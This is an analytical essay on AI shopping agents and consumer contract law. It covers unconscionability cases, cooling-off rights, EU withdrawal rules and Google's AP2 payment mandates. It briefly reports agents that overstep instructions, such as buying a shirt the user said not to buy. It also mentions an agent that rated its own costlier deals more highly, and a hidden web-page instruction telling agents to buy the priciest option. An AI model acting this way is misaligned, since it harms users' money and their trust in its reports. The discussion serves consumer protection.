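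- **Duration:** the agent takes the shortest term that meets the request, even if a longer one has a lower monthly price.
- **Renewal:** the agent accepts renewals of up to a month at the same price, and asks about anything longer or more expensive.
- **Irreversibility:** the agent asks before any significant step that the user can't undo, such as paying a large non-refundable fee or giving up an old membership at a price no longer on sale.

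The three-month figure is arbitrary, so a court would have trouble implying it. In *Trollope and Colls*, a 1973 case about a building contract, the House of Lords refused to imply a term partly because at least four different versions were possible. But a developer can choose a figure, tell users what it is and let them change it.

For these limits to work against escalation, the agent has to apply them to everything it has agreed to under the instruction and compare the total with the user's original words. Suppose the gym offers a free week, then the $49 membership, then a $30 training plan. The last step alone costs less than $50, but the two payments total $79 a month. Comparing each price with the previous one would be a mistake because, in Shi and colleagues' shopping tests, GPT-5.1 never stopped for a 20 percent increase.

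Experiments support the need for limits like these, although none tests whether the limits would work for purchases. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 models 205 tasks with unstated requirements that the agent could discover, such as respecting privacy boundaries and avoiding serious risks. The best model passed 48.3 percent of the tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents complied less well with constraints when instructions were unclear, and seldom asked for clarification. It advises users to state constraints before they delegate, but it didn't test this advice.

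The limit on irreversible steps may be the one that most needs enforcing outside the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 69 families of computer-maintenance tasks, varying how clear the instruction was and how much damage a mistake could do. Signs of greater potential damage only weakly affected whether the agents overstepped. If shopping agents behave the same way, a developer can't assume they will be more careful as the sums grow, and ordinary software that blocks the payment would be more dependable.

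### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

No contract covers everything, because people can't foresee every situation, writing terms takes effort, and some things are too hard to describe or verify. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that the objectives people give AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons, so a designer should expect gaps instead of treating each one as an error.

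Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if their contract didn't mention it. They know they might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs a way to predict what a community would treat as wrong and to weigh that against its reward. They don't propose a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, few people would care about the vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

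They also draw on economic research about jobs in which only some of the work is easy to measure. Teachers paid by test results may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. The gym instruction has the same weakness. The monthly price is easy to measure, while the freedom to leave is harder to value, and an agent that pursues the lowest monthly price will give up that freedom to save $9.

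The argument predates today's language models, which have read a great deal about everyday matters such as vases and gym contracts, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's results suggest that this knowledge doesn't reliably guide what agents do. A bigger difficulty with purchases is that the community may have no clear view. Almost everyone disapproves of breaking a vase for no reason, but plenty of people sign two-year gym contracts without anyone thinking they have done wrong. Whether a particular user should sign one depends on that user's plans, which social norms don't reveal. In such cases, keeping the user's options open by default is safer than predicting what most people would accept.

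### Deciding before the event

One objection to using implied terms as a model is that judges decide on them after a dispute, with evidence and arguments from both sides, whereas an agent has to act at once. A judge can also spend months on a single gym contract, while a mistaken rule in an agent could affect thousands of users before anyone complains.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because the legal tests are forward-looking from the time of the decision. Under the *Restatement*, the test is what the agent reasonably understood "when the agent determines how to act", and Lord Neuberger asked what reasonable people would have agreed when they made the contract. Human agents have always had to predict how others would later judge their choices. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect people to make such predictions in easy cases and rely on courts and lawyers in hard ones.

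An AI agent can't wait for a court, but it can ask the user before it signs. In the gym example, a needless question takes the user a minute, while signing the wrong contract can cost $914. The user's answer is also more trustworthy before joining, when they have no reason to misstate their preference. In court, they would have a reason to insist that they never wanted two years.

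## Unconscionability and contracts built up sale by sale

Courts won't imply a term that contradicts a written one, but under the doctrine of unconscionability they can refuse to enforce a written term when the bargain was unfair both in how it was made and in its terms. The best-known American case concerns a debt that a customer built up over years of small purchases.

### How a stereo put every earlier purchase at risk

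Between 1957 and 1962, a customer named Williams bought household goods on instalments from Walker-Thomas, a furniture store in Washington, D.C. Under each printed contract, the store owned the item until she had paid for it in full, and could take it back if she missed a payment. Another clause, which the appeals judge J. Skelly Wright called "rather obscure" in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (1965), divided each payment proportionally among all the items on which she still owed money.

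In April 1962, Williams owed $164 on her earlier purchases. She then bought a stereo for $514.95, which raised her debt to $678.95. Suppose she next paid $164. If the store had applied the money to her oldest debts, she would have owned everything except the stereo. Under the clause, only about 24 percent of the payment went to the older items:

| | Owed before the payment | Owed after, if the oldest debts come first | Owed after, under the clause |
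|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier purchases | $164.00 | $0 | $124.39 |
| Stereo | $514.95 | $514.95 | $390.56 |
| What the store could take back | Everything | The stereo | Everything |

Each payment reduces the balance on every item by the same fraction, the payment divided by the total debt, so no item is paid off until all of them are. Buying the stereo therefore raised the amount she had to pay to own her earlier purchases outright from $164 to $678.95.

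Williams soon missed a payment, and the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. She had paid $1,400 towards $1,800 worth of goods. Those totals would leave $400 owing, not $678.95, and Wright doesn't explain the difference. In a companion case, *Thorne v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company*, the customers had paid $1,422 towards goods worth $1,855, and the store again claimed every item.

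The clause worked like a cancellation fee that grew with each purchase. A buyer who stopped paying for the stereo would also lose a bed she had almost paid off, so it could make sense to keep paying even if the stereo was a bad buy. An agent in her position could therefore escalate its commitment without any sunk-cost bias.

The store knew that Williams was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government, because the back of the stereo contract recorded the payment and her social worker's name. A lower court strongly condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no legal power to help her. Wright's appeals court held that judges did have that power. It did not decide whether the contracts were unconscionable, and sent the case back for a trial court to do so.

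### What a court looks for

Wright described unconscionability as an "absence of meaningful choice" for one side, together with terms "unreasonably favorable to the other party". Lawyers call unfairness in how the parties made the contract procedural, and unfairness in its terms substantive. On procedure, Wright considered whether one side had far more bargaining power, and whether the other had a reasonable chance to understand the terms or whether the seller had hidden them in fine print. On substance, he borrowed a somewhat circular test from the contracts scholar Arthur Corbin, under which the terms must be "so extreme as to appear unconscionable" by the standards and business practices of the time and place.

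The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted with variations, gives judges this power over sales of goods. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-302* lets a judge who finds that a contract or clause was unconscionable "at the time it was made" refuse to enforce the contract, enforce it without the clause, or limit the clause's effect. A judge could, for example, let Walker-Thomas take back the stereo but not the older furniture.

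According to the code's official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) publishes with the District's version of the section, the section is meant to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise". It is not meant to change how a contract allocates risk just because one side had more bargaining power. That is in slight tension with Wright's emphasis on unequal power. But he treated inequality as a reason to doubt that the weaker side had a real choice, and he still required that the terms themselves be unfair.

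Courts judge whether a contract is unconscionable as of the time it was made. When a court considers the last contract in a series, the circumstances therefore include all the earlier purchases, and that history can help the customer. But the court can't find the first small sale unconscionable because of what the seller did later. Under UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting, a series of accepted upgrades may instead count against the user.

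### Fourteen dance courses

In February 1961, Audrey Vokes, a 51-year-old widow who hoped to become an accomplished dancer, went to a party at an Arthur Murray dance studio in Florida. She bought eight half-hour lessons for $14.50. She eventually bought 14 courses totalling 2,302 hours, for about $31,000. The price rose from about $3.60 an hour for the first lessons to an average of about $13.50.

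StudyBuddy Pro's *Vokes v. Arthur Murray, Inc* reproduces part of the 1968 opinion, which describes one of the later sales. Vokes still had 1,100 unused hours, enough for ten hours a week for two years, when the studio sold her another 347 hours for $4,235.74 so that she would qualify for a gold medal.

The Florida court relied on misrepresentation, not unconscionability. Vokes alleged that the studio had falsely told her she was improving and had excellent potential. Such praise usually counts as opinion, which can't support a claim of misrepresentation. The court made an exception because the studio knew far more about dancing than she did. It allowed her claim to proceed without deciding whether her allegations were true.

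False praise could mislead a shopping agent even though the agent doesn't want to become a dancer itself, because a favorable progress report raises its estimate of the chance of success. The agent could check the report against facts the seller doesn't control, or decline to buy more lessons while the user still has 1,100 hours left.

Misrepresentation may help users more than unconscionability when a seller escalates their commitments at ordinary prices, because users don't have to show that the terms were extreme. Suppose a broadband company tells an agent that a household needs a faster connection, although the company's data show that the household uses a tenth of its present speed. The company might call its advice an opinion, but *Vokes* suggests that a court could treat it as a statement of fact.

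### A higher price halfway through

In some deals, the first agreement leaves one side dependent on the other, which can then demand more. In *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico* (Ross, 1902), a group of men had agreed in San Francisco to work a fishing season in Alaska for $50 or $60 each, plus two cents for every red salmon they helped catch. Soon after they arrived, they stopped work and demanded $100. The company had about $150,000 invested in a salmon cannery there, the season was short, and it couldn't find replacements. After several days its superintendent signed a new contract, though he told the men he had no authority to do so.

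At the end of the season, the company paid only the original rates, and the appeals court sided with it. Even if the superintendent had authority to promise higher pay, the men had promised in return only the work they already owed. The new promise therefore lacked consideration, the legal term for what each side gives in exchange.

Not all judges agreed with this approach. The trial judge had upheld the new contract because the men got reasonable pay and the company got to use its cannery. An earlier Michigan court had let an ice company enforce a price increase from $1.75 to $3 a ton, which a brewery had agreed to after the ice company stopped deliveries. Ross thought such a rule would reward people for breaking their contracts.

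An agent may face a similar demand. Suppose it hires a removal company for $700, and once the furniture is in the van, the company demands another $300 to deliver it. If the furniture is worth several thousand dollars, agreeing is the rational choice. Under the rule in *Alaska Packers*, the user could agree and later refuse to pay the extra $300. But if the agent has already paid, the user has to recover the money, which is harder. So the agent should try to delay the extra payment and tell the company it is agreeing under protest.

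A seller can often avoid the rule by adding something to the deal. If the movers also offer to carry the boxes upstairs, they are giving something new for the $300, and courts don't usually ask whether it is worth that much. The rule also doesn't prevent an ordinary upgrade, such as a faster connection for a higher price.

The Uniform Commercial Code treats sales of goods differently. Wiki Law School's *Alaska Packers v. Domenico* explains that a change made in good faith is valid even if one side gives nothing new. If the price of timber jumps, a furniture maker can ask for 10 percent more for a sofa it is already building, and can enforce the increase if the buyer agrees. It probably couldn't enforce the same increase if its only reason was that the buyer had already thrown out the old sofa. An agent that receives such a demand should ask the seller to explain and document the reason, since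 it may determine whether the increase is enforceable.

### Whether reading every term is enough

One view is that users need the unconscionability doctrine much less when AI agents contract for them. People often don't read contracts, and long disclosures can make their decisions worse. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) suggests that agents could greatly reduce this problem. An agent can read a forty-page contract in seconds, and a capable one could probably work out how the Walker-Thomas clause operated. It could also compare other sellers. If the agent understood the terms and had alternatives, the seller can argue that the terms were no surprise and that the user had a choice. Agency law may strengthen this argument, because it generally treats the principal as knowing what the agent knows.

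The opposing view is that the user never saw the terms. Sellers usually defend standard online terms by arguing that the customer could have read them before clicking. FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, thinks this defence is much weaker when the user was "structurally absent" from the checkout. Forkast, reporting on a paper from the American Arbitration Association, similarly says that disclosure and informed consent are tools for human users and stop working when an agent makes the purchase.

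The user's absence alone can't make a contract unconscionable. Someone who sends a human agent to buy a house is also absent from the negotiations, and that doesn't make the purchase unfair. The user also chose to delegate. FBT Gibbons accepts that a term doesn't become more one-sided because an agent agreed to it, and expects courts to remain reluctant to throw out standard terms.

A better argument for the user is that an agent can read a term and still give in to pressure, as the tests of shopping agents suggest. Reading a term protects the user against surprise more than against oppression. If no other store would have sold to Williams on credit, an agent could have warned her about the clause but not given her a better choice. But an agent that accepted the first offer when it could have contacted ten sellers did have a choice, even if it chose badly.

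A user with a strong procedural argument may still lose because of the contract's terms. Suppose a user owes $90 for the last two months of a broadband contract at $45 a month. The agent accepts a faster connection at $54 a month, under a clause that restarts the twelve-month term with every upgrade, so the user now owes $648. An agent that compared only the monthly prices would find an increase of $9. The clause resembles the one in *Walker-Thomas*, since a small new purchase extends an old commitment. But if such clauses are normal in the trade, a court applying Corbin's test would probably enforce it.

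### Tactics designed for a model's weaknesses

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 tended to overlook small price increases but stop at large ones. Suppose a seller tests popular agents, finds the same pattern, and then raises its prices in small steps. Whether this is unconscionable is an open question.

Older cases give the user some support. Wright cited a description of English cases in which one party "took advantage of the other's ignorance of arithmetic". A seller that relies on agents confusing the listed price with the full price is doing something close to this. The seller's test results would also make it hard to claim that the overcharge was an accident.

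The seller could reply that businesses have always studied their customers, and that a price of $9.99 also exploits a weakness. It could add that the user chose the agent. Zhu and colleagues concluded that people with weaker agents face significant losses against stronger ones, but under the official comment to section 2-302, a bargaining advantage isn't enough to undo a contract. The user would also have to show that the terms were extreme. If the tactic led an agent to buy an ordinary package at an ordinary price, the contract may not be unconscionable, even if the seller behaved badly.

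The user's case is probably strongest when a tactic's only purpose is to defeat the agent's judgement. For example, a web page might contain an instruction, invisible to human shoppers, for agents to buy the most expensive option. An agent that follows it hasn't made a meaningful choice on the user's behalf. A gradual price increase is harder to condemn, because the agent can see each new price and refuse it.

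Recent scholarship has mostly approached the problem differently. In *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, Lombardi (2026) asks whether unconscionability can deal with algorithmic decisions, but focuses mainly on businesses that use AI to write terms consumers can't understand. The European Law Institute's model rules, announced in *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), address the problem more directly. Article 23 would forbid a business from designing or operating its online interface in a way likely to materially impair a digital assistant's ability to do its job.

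This would help users because, unlike with unconscionability, they wouldn't have to prove that the final contract was one-sided. The wording follows an EU ban on manipulative design aimed at people, but it refers to the assistant's functions rather than its "free and informed decisions", which avoids suggesting that software has free will. It is less clear whether the article would cover a seller's negotiation messages as well as its website design.

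### Why users can't rely on a court

Courts rarely find contracts unconscionable, especially when the buyer is a business, which they usually expect to look after itself. One exception is a 1937 case cited in the official comment that the D.C. Council publishes. A shipment of ketchup had defects that only a microscope could reveal, and the court refused to apply the contract's deadline for complaints to them. But a company whose purchasing agent agrees to a high price in plain terms has little reason to expect such help.

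The doctrine also helps people who still owe money more than people who have paid. According to the *Sales and Leases Outline*, courts generally treat it as a defence and don't award damages for it. Williams could use it because the store was suing her. When an agent pays by card at once, the seller already has its money and has no need to sue.

Another problem is that few people would go to court over $9 a month. AI could make such claims cheaper to bring, but in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman expects firms to respond with their own bots and to rely more on procedural rules to avoid arguing about whether a contract was fair.

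These limits are a reason to build protection into the agent's software. Desai (2026) argues that modern software engineering can address several concerns about AI agents in ways that are arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents. He points in particular to client-server systems, in which one program sends a request and another decides whether to carry it out. A separate program could hold back a purchase until the agent has answered a few questions that the three cases suggest:

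- How much would the user owe this seller in total, and could a missed payment put earlier purchases at risk?
- How much of what the user has already bought is still unused?
- If the price has gone up since the original agreement, what is the seller offering in return?

No experiment has tested these particular questions, though a checking tool did help the agent in Li and colleagues' simulated shop.

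A regulator can also limit a seller's contracts in advance. Bell (1972), in *Arthur Murray Studio of Washington Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, reviewed an order against four dance studios that had used sales methods like those in *Vokes*. One 69-year-old widow had signed seven contracts in a year, totaling $17,820. Another customer testified that staff pressed her to make a small purchase about every two weeks and a large one about every two months.

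The commission barred the studios from letting any customer commit to more than $1,500 at a time, roughly the price of the lessons needed to reach a basic standard. The studios argued that the cap was unnecessary, partly because the order already gave customers seven days to cancel. The court disagreed and upheld it. The cap applied whether or not a customer could prove unfairness, but it limited only what she could owe at one time, so a customer who had paid for one course could still buy another.

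## Cooling-off periods when software makes the purchase

A cooling-off period lets a buyer cancel within a fixed number of days without giving a reason. The buyer doesn't have to persuade a judge that the contract was unfair, as they would to escape an unconscionable contract. But cooling-off periods may not protect a user whose agent buys the wrong thing. The main US rule doesn't cover ordinary online purchases, and in the EU the period can end before the user learns of the purchase.

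### Three business days or fourteen days

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which made the order against the dance studios, issued its general rule in 1972. The *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* lets a consumer cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. It applies when a seller "personally solicits" a sale of at least $25 in the buyer's home, or at least $130 elsewhere away from the seller's own premises, such as in a rented hotel ballroom. The seller must give the buyer two copies of a cancellation form and tell the buyer aloud about the right to cancel.

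Two details of the rule are relevant to escalating commitments. The price thresholds apply "whether under single or multiple contracts", so a seller can't avoid the rule by splitting a $100 sale into five $20 contracts. Someone who invites a repairer to fix a washing machine can't cancel the repair, but they can cancel a maintenance plan the repairer sells them during the visit.

The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule will rarely help an agent's user. It exempts sales made entirely by mail or telephone, and the FTC's consumer guidance says that sales made entirely online are also excluded. Unless another law applies, the user depends on the shop's returns policy.

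The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made at a distance, including online. The period starts on delivery for goods and when the contract is made for services. The right doesn't cover goods made to order, food that spoils quickly, or hotel rooms, car hire and leisure bookings for fixed dates. It also excludes most passenger tickets, so it offers little help with an agent's travel bookings.

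| Purchase | FTC rule | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent orders headphones online | No right to cancel | 14 days from delivery |
| Agent signs a broadband contract online | No right to cancel | 14 days from the contract |
| Agent books a hotel room for fixed dates | No right to cancel | No right to cancel |
| Visiting salesperson sells the user a $300 water filter at home | Three business days | 14 days from delivery |

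Shoppers have sometimes struggled to use the EU right of withdrawal. Euro Weekly News' *The EU is about to make cancelling online purchases much easier* (2026) reports that consumer organisations had long complained of websites where the option to cancel was harder to find than the option to buy. Since 19 June 2026, online shops have had to provide a clear, easy-to-find withdrawal function, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*. Consumers can still withdraw by form or email.

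In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. A second proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive to reduce burdens on traders. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists subscriptions and AI agents among the problems the package addresses. But Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, treat its protection of consumers who use agents as a question for further study. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the main regulation would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

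### Pressure, missing information and second thoughts

The FTC's rule is mainly a response to sales pressure. Its text refers to people who have bought something they "do not want, do not need, or cannot afford". The EU directive's preamble also mentions pressure and surprise in doorstep sales, but its reason for covering distance sales is that buyers can't see the goods first. A cooling-off period also allows for second thoughts, since someone may want something badly during a sales pitch but lose interest by the next morning.

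Pressure affects agents too, though in the tests described earlier, low-stock messages influenced them more than urgency did. Missing information is at least as serious a problem with an agent, because it can't try on a pair of shoes and may know less than the user does about what the user would like.

A three-day cooling-off period gives a person time to calm down, but waiting alone gives a model no reason to decide differently if it rereads the same history. It needs new information, such as the user's reaction or a competitor's price, or a history with the sales pitch removed. The waiting period is therefore mainly useful to the user, provided the user knows it has begun.

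### What the buyer learns and what the goods lose

In *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner analyse withdrawal as a trade-off. Buyers learn more about the goods the longer they keep them, but the goods lose value in the meantime.

Suppose a pair of headphones costs $100, and the seller can resell an opened pair for $70. If they pinch the buyer's ears, they are worth only $20 to her, so returning them produces a gain of $50 (ignoring postage). If they are only slightly disappointing, they might be worth $90 to her. She will still return them for a full refund of $100, even though the seller can resell them for only $70, a loss of $20.

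A return creates value only if the goods are worth more to the seller after the return than they are to the buyer. If the refund equals their value to the seller, $70 here, the buyer will return the headphones in exactly those cases. But a refund below the full price also makes it riskier to buy something unseen. Under EU law, the buyer normally pays the return postage and for any loss in value from handling the goods more than necessary to check them, and the seller bears the rest of the cost.

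The trade-off helps explain the exceptions to the right of withdrawal. A hotel can't sell tonight's room tomorrow, and a suit cut for one customer is worth little to anyone else. Broadband is better suited to withdrawal, because customers learn a lot about the connection by using it for a week and the seller can charge them for that week.

When an agent makes a purchase, the user also has to check whether it bought the right thing. They can often do this within minutes by reading the order, before the goods ship and lose any value. A short period for checking the order would therefore let users catch many of an agent's mistakes at little cost to the seller. The law firm Linklaters recommends that businesses using AI agents consider "post-transaction grace periods", and a delay built into the payment system could have a similar effect.

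### How often people cancel

People seem to make little use of these rights. For a 2014 article, the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that had to offer cooling-off periods, and they reported that customers rarely cancelled. His title calls written notice of the right "illusory consumer protection". Customers may also rarely cancel because they are satisfied, or because sellers push less hard when they know a buyer can back out. But the right is a weak safeguard if people don't know about it or never get round to using it.

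In his book *Influence*, Cialdini describes door-to-door companies that reduced cancellations by having customers fill in the sales agreement themselves. He attributes this to commitment, because people tend to stand by what they have written down. His evidence is the companies' own experience, which is less convincing than a controlled experiment. Cancellations may also have fallen because customers who write out the terms understand them better and have fewer surprises later.

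When an agent shops, it fills in the form instead of the user. If Cialdini is right, the user should feel less committed to the purchase and find it easier to cancel. However, the completed form is in the agent's history, so the agent may now be biased towards keeping the purchase.

### Notice to the agent and the start of the clock

The FTC's rule requires the seller to inform "each buyer", and the EU directive requires the seller to inform the consumer. Neither settles whether telling the buyer's software is enough. Linklaters lists how cooling-off periods apply to agents' purchases among the open legal questions.

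A seller has a good argument that notifying the agent of the right to cancel is enough. Agency law generally treats notice to an agent as notice to the principal. If the agent is only a tool, a message to it resembles a letter in the user's mailbox, which counts even if the user never opens it. The counterargument is that the notice is meant to make a person reconsider, which it can't do if no person sees it.

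In the EU, the withdrawal period can last up to 12 months longer if the seller doesn't tell the consumer about the right to withdraw. A seller can avoid doubt about whether it has done so by emailing the user directly. The agent should also send its own notice with the item, the total owed, the last day to cancel and the cost of cancelling. The notice should leave out the agent's opinion of the deal, since GPT-4o rated some of its more expensive deals more highly.

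For services, the agent starts the clock by making the contract, whether or not the user knows. This makes the right weak against escalating commitments. Suppose a broadband company in the EU makes a series of offers to an agent, which accepts each one:

| Agreement | Date | Last day to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month contract | 1 July | 15 July |
| Faster connection | 20 July | 3 August |
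| Television bundle | 10 August | 24 August |

A user who first looks at the account on 12 August can cancel only the bundle. By leaving more than two weeks between offers, the company prevents the user from ever undoing more than one step at a time. The table is also based on the assumption that each upgrade is a new contract. If a court treated the upgrades as changes to the first contract, the user might not get a new withdrawal period.

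Free trials raise a similar problem. In a 2023 case about Sofatutor, an online tutoring service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a free trial that turns into a paid subscription gives the consumer one right of withdrawal, and a second only if the seller didn't make clear at the start that payment would follow. After a 30-day trial, the withdrawal period is therefore usually over before the first payment. An agent that signs up for a trial should tell the user when that payment is due, and cancel before then unless the user wants to continue.

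The agent could also apply the idea behind the FTC's price threshold by treating related contracts as one purchase. It would then not accept an upgrade until the user had seen the previous agreement and the new total.

### Letting the agent cancel

An EU consumer withdraws from a purchase by making a clear statement, and someone acting for them can normally send it. But permission to buy doesn't necessarily include permission to cancel, and after a mistaken cancellation the user may find that the item has sold out or the discount has ended. The agent should ask the user before the cooling-off period ends. The user could also decide in advance what happens if they don't reply. A reasonable default would be to keep purchases that match the user's instruction and cancel those that exceed it.

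The agent may not be a good judge of which purchases to return. Experiments on whether models favour their own earlier answers and work have given mixed results. None of them asked a model whether to return something it had bought, so a bias towards keeping its purchases is only a plausible risk.

If the negotiation history causes the bias, a fresh copy of the model should judge the purchase better. It could receive the user's original words, the item, the price and the return terms, but not the negotiation. It would still need to know about earlier contracts with the same seller to detect an escalation.

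An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a payment that the user could still recover. Suppose it buys a $200 desk that turns out to be worth $150 to the user, and returning it costs $10. An agent that has learned to disregard money already spent might keep the desk because it is worth more than nothing. Under the condition set out earlier for refunds and fees, the agent should compare the $150 with the $190 the user would get back, and return the desk. Once the withdrawal period ends, the $200 becomes a sunk cost and the user should keep the desk.

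The agent's provider may also have an interest in whether the user cancels, since a cancellation would cost it any commission on the sale. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) suggests that providers may need to disclose such commercial relationships and design their agents to be loyal to the user. Disclosure would tell the user about the conflict of interest but wouldn't make the agent any more likely to cancel.

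### The case for adapting EU consumer law

EU law concentrates its protection around the moment a contract is made, which Busch (2025) calls the "magical moment" in *Consumer Law for AI Agents*. Information duties, consent rules and withdrawal rights all assume that a person is making a decision at about that time. A user who delegates decides earlier, when choosing an agent and setting its limits, so Busch argues that the law should also regulate how companies design agents.

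Busch would also change the rules on information. Agents can cope with long disclosures, so sellers could provide more detail in machine-readable form. He rejects the alternative, which is to let sellers give agents less information because agents can find it elsewhere, since a consumer's protection would then depend on how capable their agent was.

He also wants EU law to recognise contracts made through agents, protect agents from manipulation, and stop sellers from blocking them without a good reason, such as preventing bulk purchases of concert tickets.

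Some agents click through websites as a person would, but others exchange structured messages with a shop's computer and never encounter a withdrawal button. For the second kind, Busch suggests in a later paper requiring an equivalent "withdrawal API", a standard way for one program to send another a cancellation. The need is less urgent because these agents can still withdraw by email. But email is not as easy as the June 2026 rule meant withdrawal to be, and a standard message could give the user immediate proof of the withdrawal date.

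Busch also points out that consumers must explicitly acknowledge that they are agreeing to pay, usually by clicking a button, and that it is unclear whether an agent can do this for them. Under the directive, a consumer isn't bound by an online order if the seller didn't properly obtain this acknowledgement. If an agent's click didn't count, some users could get out of a purchase long after the 14-day cooling-off period. Sellers would then have a strong reason to refuse agents' orders or ask a person to confirm them.

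Busch's argument for earlier protection is convincing, because a spending limit can prevent a purchase, while the right to withdraw can only reverse it afterwards. But withdrawal is no less important, because if nobody reviewed the order, the days afterwards may be the user's first chance to see what the agent has done. Busch also thinks that agents would be better than people at remembering to cancel unused trials and gym memberships. If so, agents could make a rarely used right much more effective.

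### Higher prices and abuse

That prospect worries sellers. A right that costs them little while few people use it could become expensive if software uses it automatically. Suppose every returned pair of headphones costs the seller $30, and it recovers this from the customers who keep theirs. If a share *r* of orders comes back, the extra cost per completed sale is

30*r* / (1 − *r*)

This is $3.33 at a return rate of 10 percent and $12.86 at 30 percent. Customers whose agents never cancel would also pay it.

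Agents could also exploit the right to cancel. An agent might order three jackets, intending to keep only one, or buy a television, watch the price for two weeks, and cancel and reorder if it falls. Consumers don't have to give a reason, so the seller can't refuse just because nothing was wrong with the television. An agent could instead ask for a refund of the price difference, as OpenAI's dots can. This would save both sides the cost of a second delivery, but the seller may have no duty to agree.

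The objection is strongest when the agent cancels for any small gain, and much weaker when it cancels automatically only if an order contains an unrequested item, exceeds the user's limit or otherwise differs from the instruction. The agent can check for these errors straight away, usually before the goods have left the warehouse. Charging buyers for returns that involve no such error would discourage them, although the EU directive limits what sellers can charge.

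Who should pay also depends on who caused the mistake. If a seller added a warranty to the cart without being asked, more cancellations give it a reason to stop. If the agent misread an honest page, its provider can best prevent the next error, but under the current rules the seller and the user share the cost of the return. Sellers who can't pass this cost to the provider may prefer to block agents, as Amazon does. Busch's proposal would restrict such blocking, which makes it more important to decide who pays for agents' mistakes.

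## Payment mandates, spending limits and independent review

Courts and cancellation rights help only after an agent has agreed to something. A payment system with a reliable record of what the user allowed can act earlier, by refusing to pay for anything else. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a way to create that record. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for secure logins.

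### How AP2 records a purchase

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, is built on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each starts out "open", as a set of limits, and the agent later "closes" it by tying it to a particular order. (Articles about the first version describe intent, cart and payment mandates instead, according to the documentation for FARIGATE, software that checks mandates.)

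AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. If the user won't be there when that happens, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which lists acceptable shoes and shops, and an open payment mandate, which sets the maximum price.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, shows both mandates to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both contain the agent's digital key, so no other program can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
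3. The agent finds the shoes for $95 and fills a cart. The shop signs a description of the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. Both contain a code computed from the shop's description, so nobody can change the order unnoticed.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which compares the payment with the user's limits and issues a payment token.
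6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which compares the order with the user's list and starts the payment. The shop's payment processor checks the payment mandate too.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which record either success or an error.

A user who is present at the checkout approves the finished order directly, so there is no need for open mandates.

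Ordinary software carries out all the checks. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from taking over an agent, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. If a seller talks an agent into a bad purchase, the payment must still fall within the user's limits to go through.

The list of goods also protects the user, because the shop must reject an order that contains anything extra. This would block the unrequested donation in Shi and colleagues' shopping tests. But the list names specific products, so it works better when the user wants a known pair of shoes than when they want "accounting software". If a request is too vague, the shop can require the user to come back and confirm the order.

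The protection a mandate gives depends on its wording, which the agent drafts first. If the agent misunderstands the request, the user has to notice the mistake on the approval screen. Under AP2, shops are also expected to offer extras and upgrades through the agent, which should pass them on to the user but deals with them alone when the user is absent.

### A record is not a refund

One criticism of these records is that they can prove what happened but not undo it. Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing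 links the charge to the instruction.

AP2 is meant to supply that link. A shop that follows it must refuse an order without a suitable checkout mandate, so the shirt order should fail. The agent could still buy from a shop that accepts an ordinary login, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. If an unwanted purchase goes through, AP2 doesn't specify who should pay. Its mandates and receipts can serve as evidence, but the specification leaves the process for resolving disputes to others.

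A signed mandate can also count against the user. It is strong proof that the agent had actual authority, so someone who signs a loosely worded one may find it harder to get out of a purchase than someone who signed nothing.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, also focuses on records. It would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify what a user delegated. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the different companies involved.

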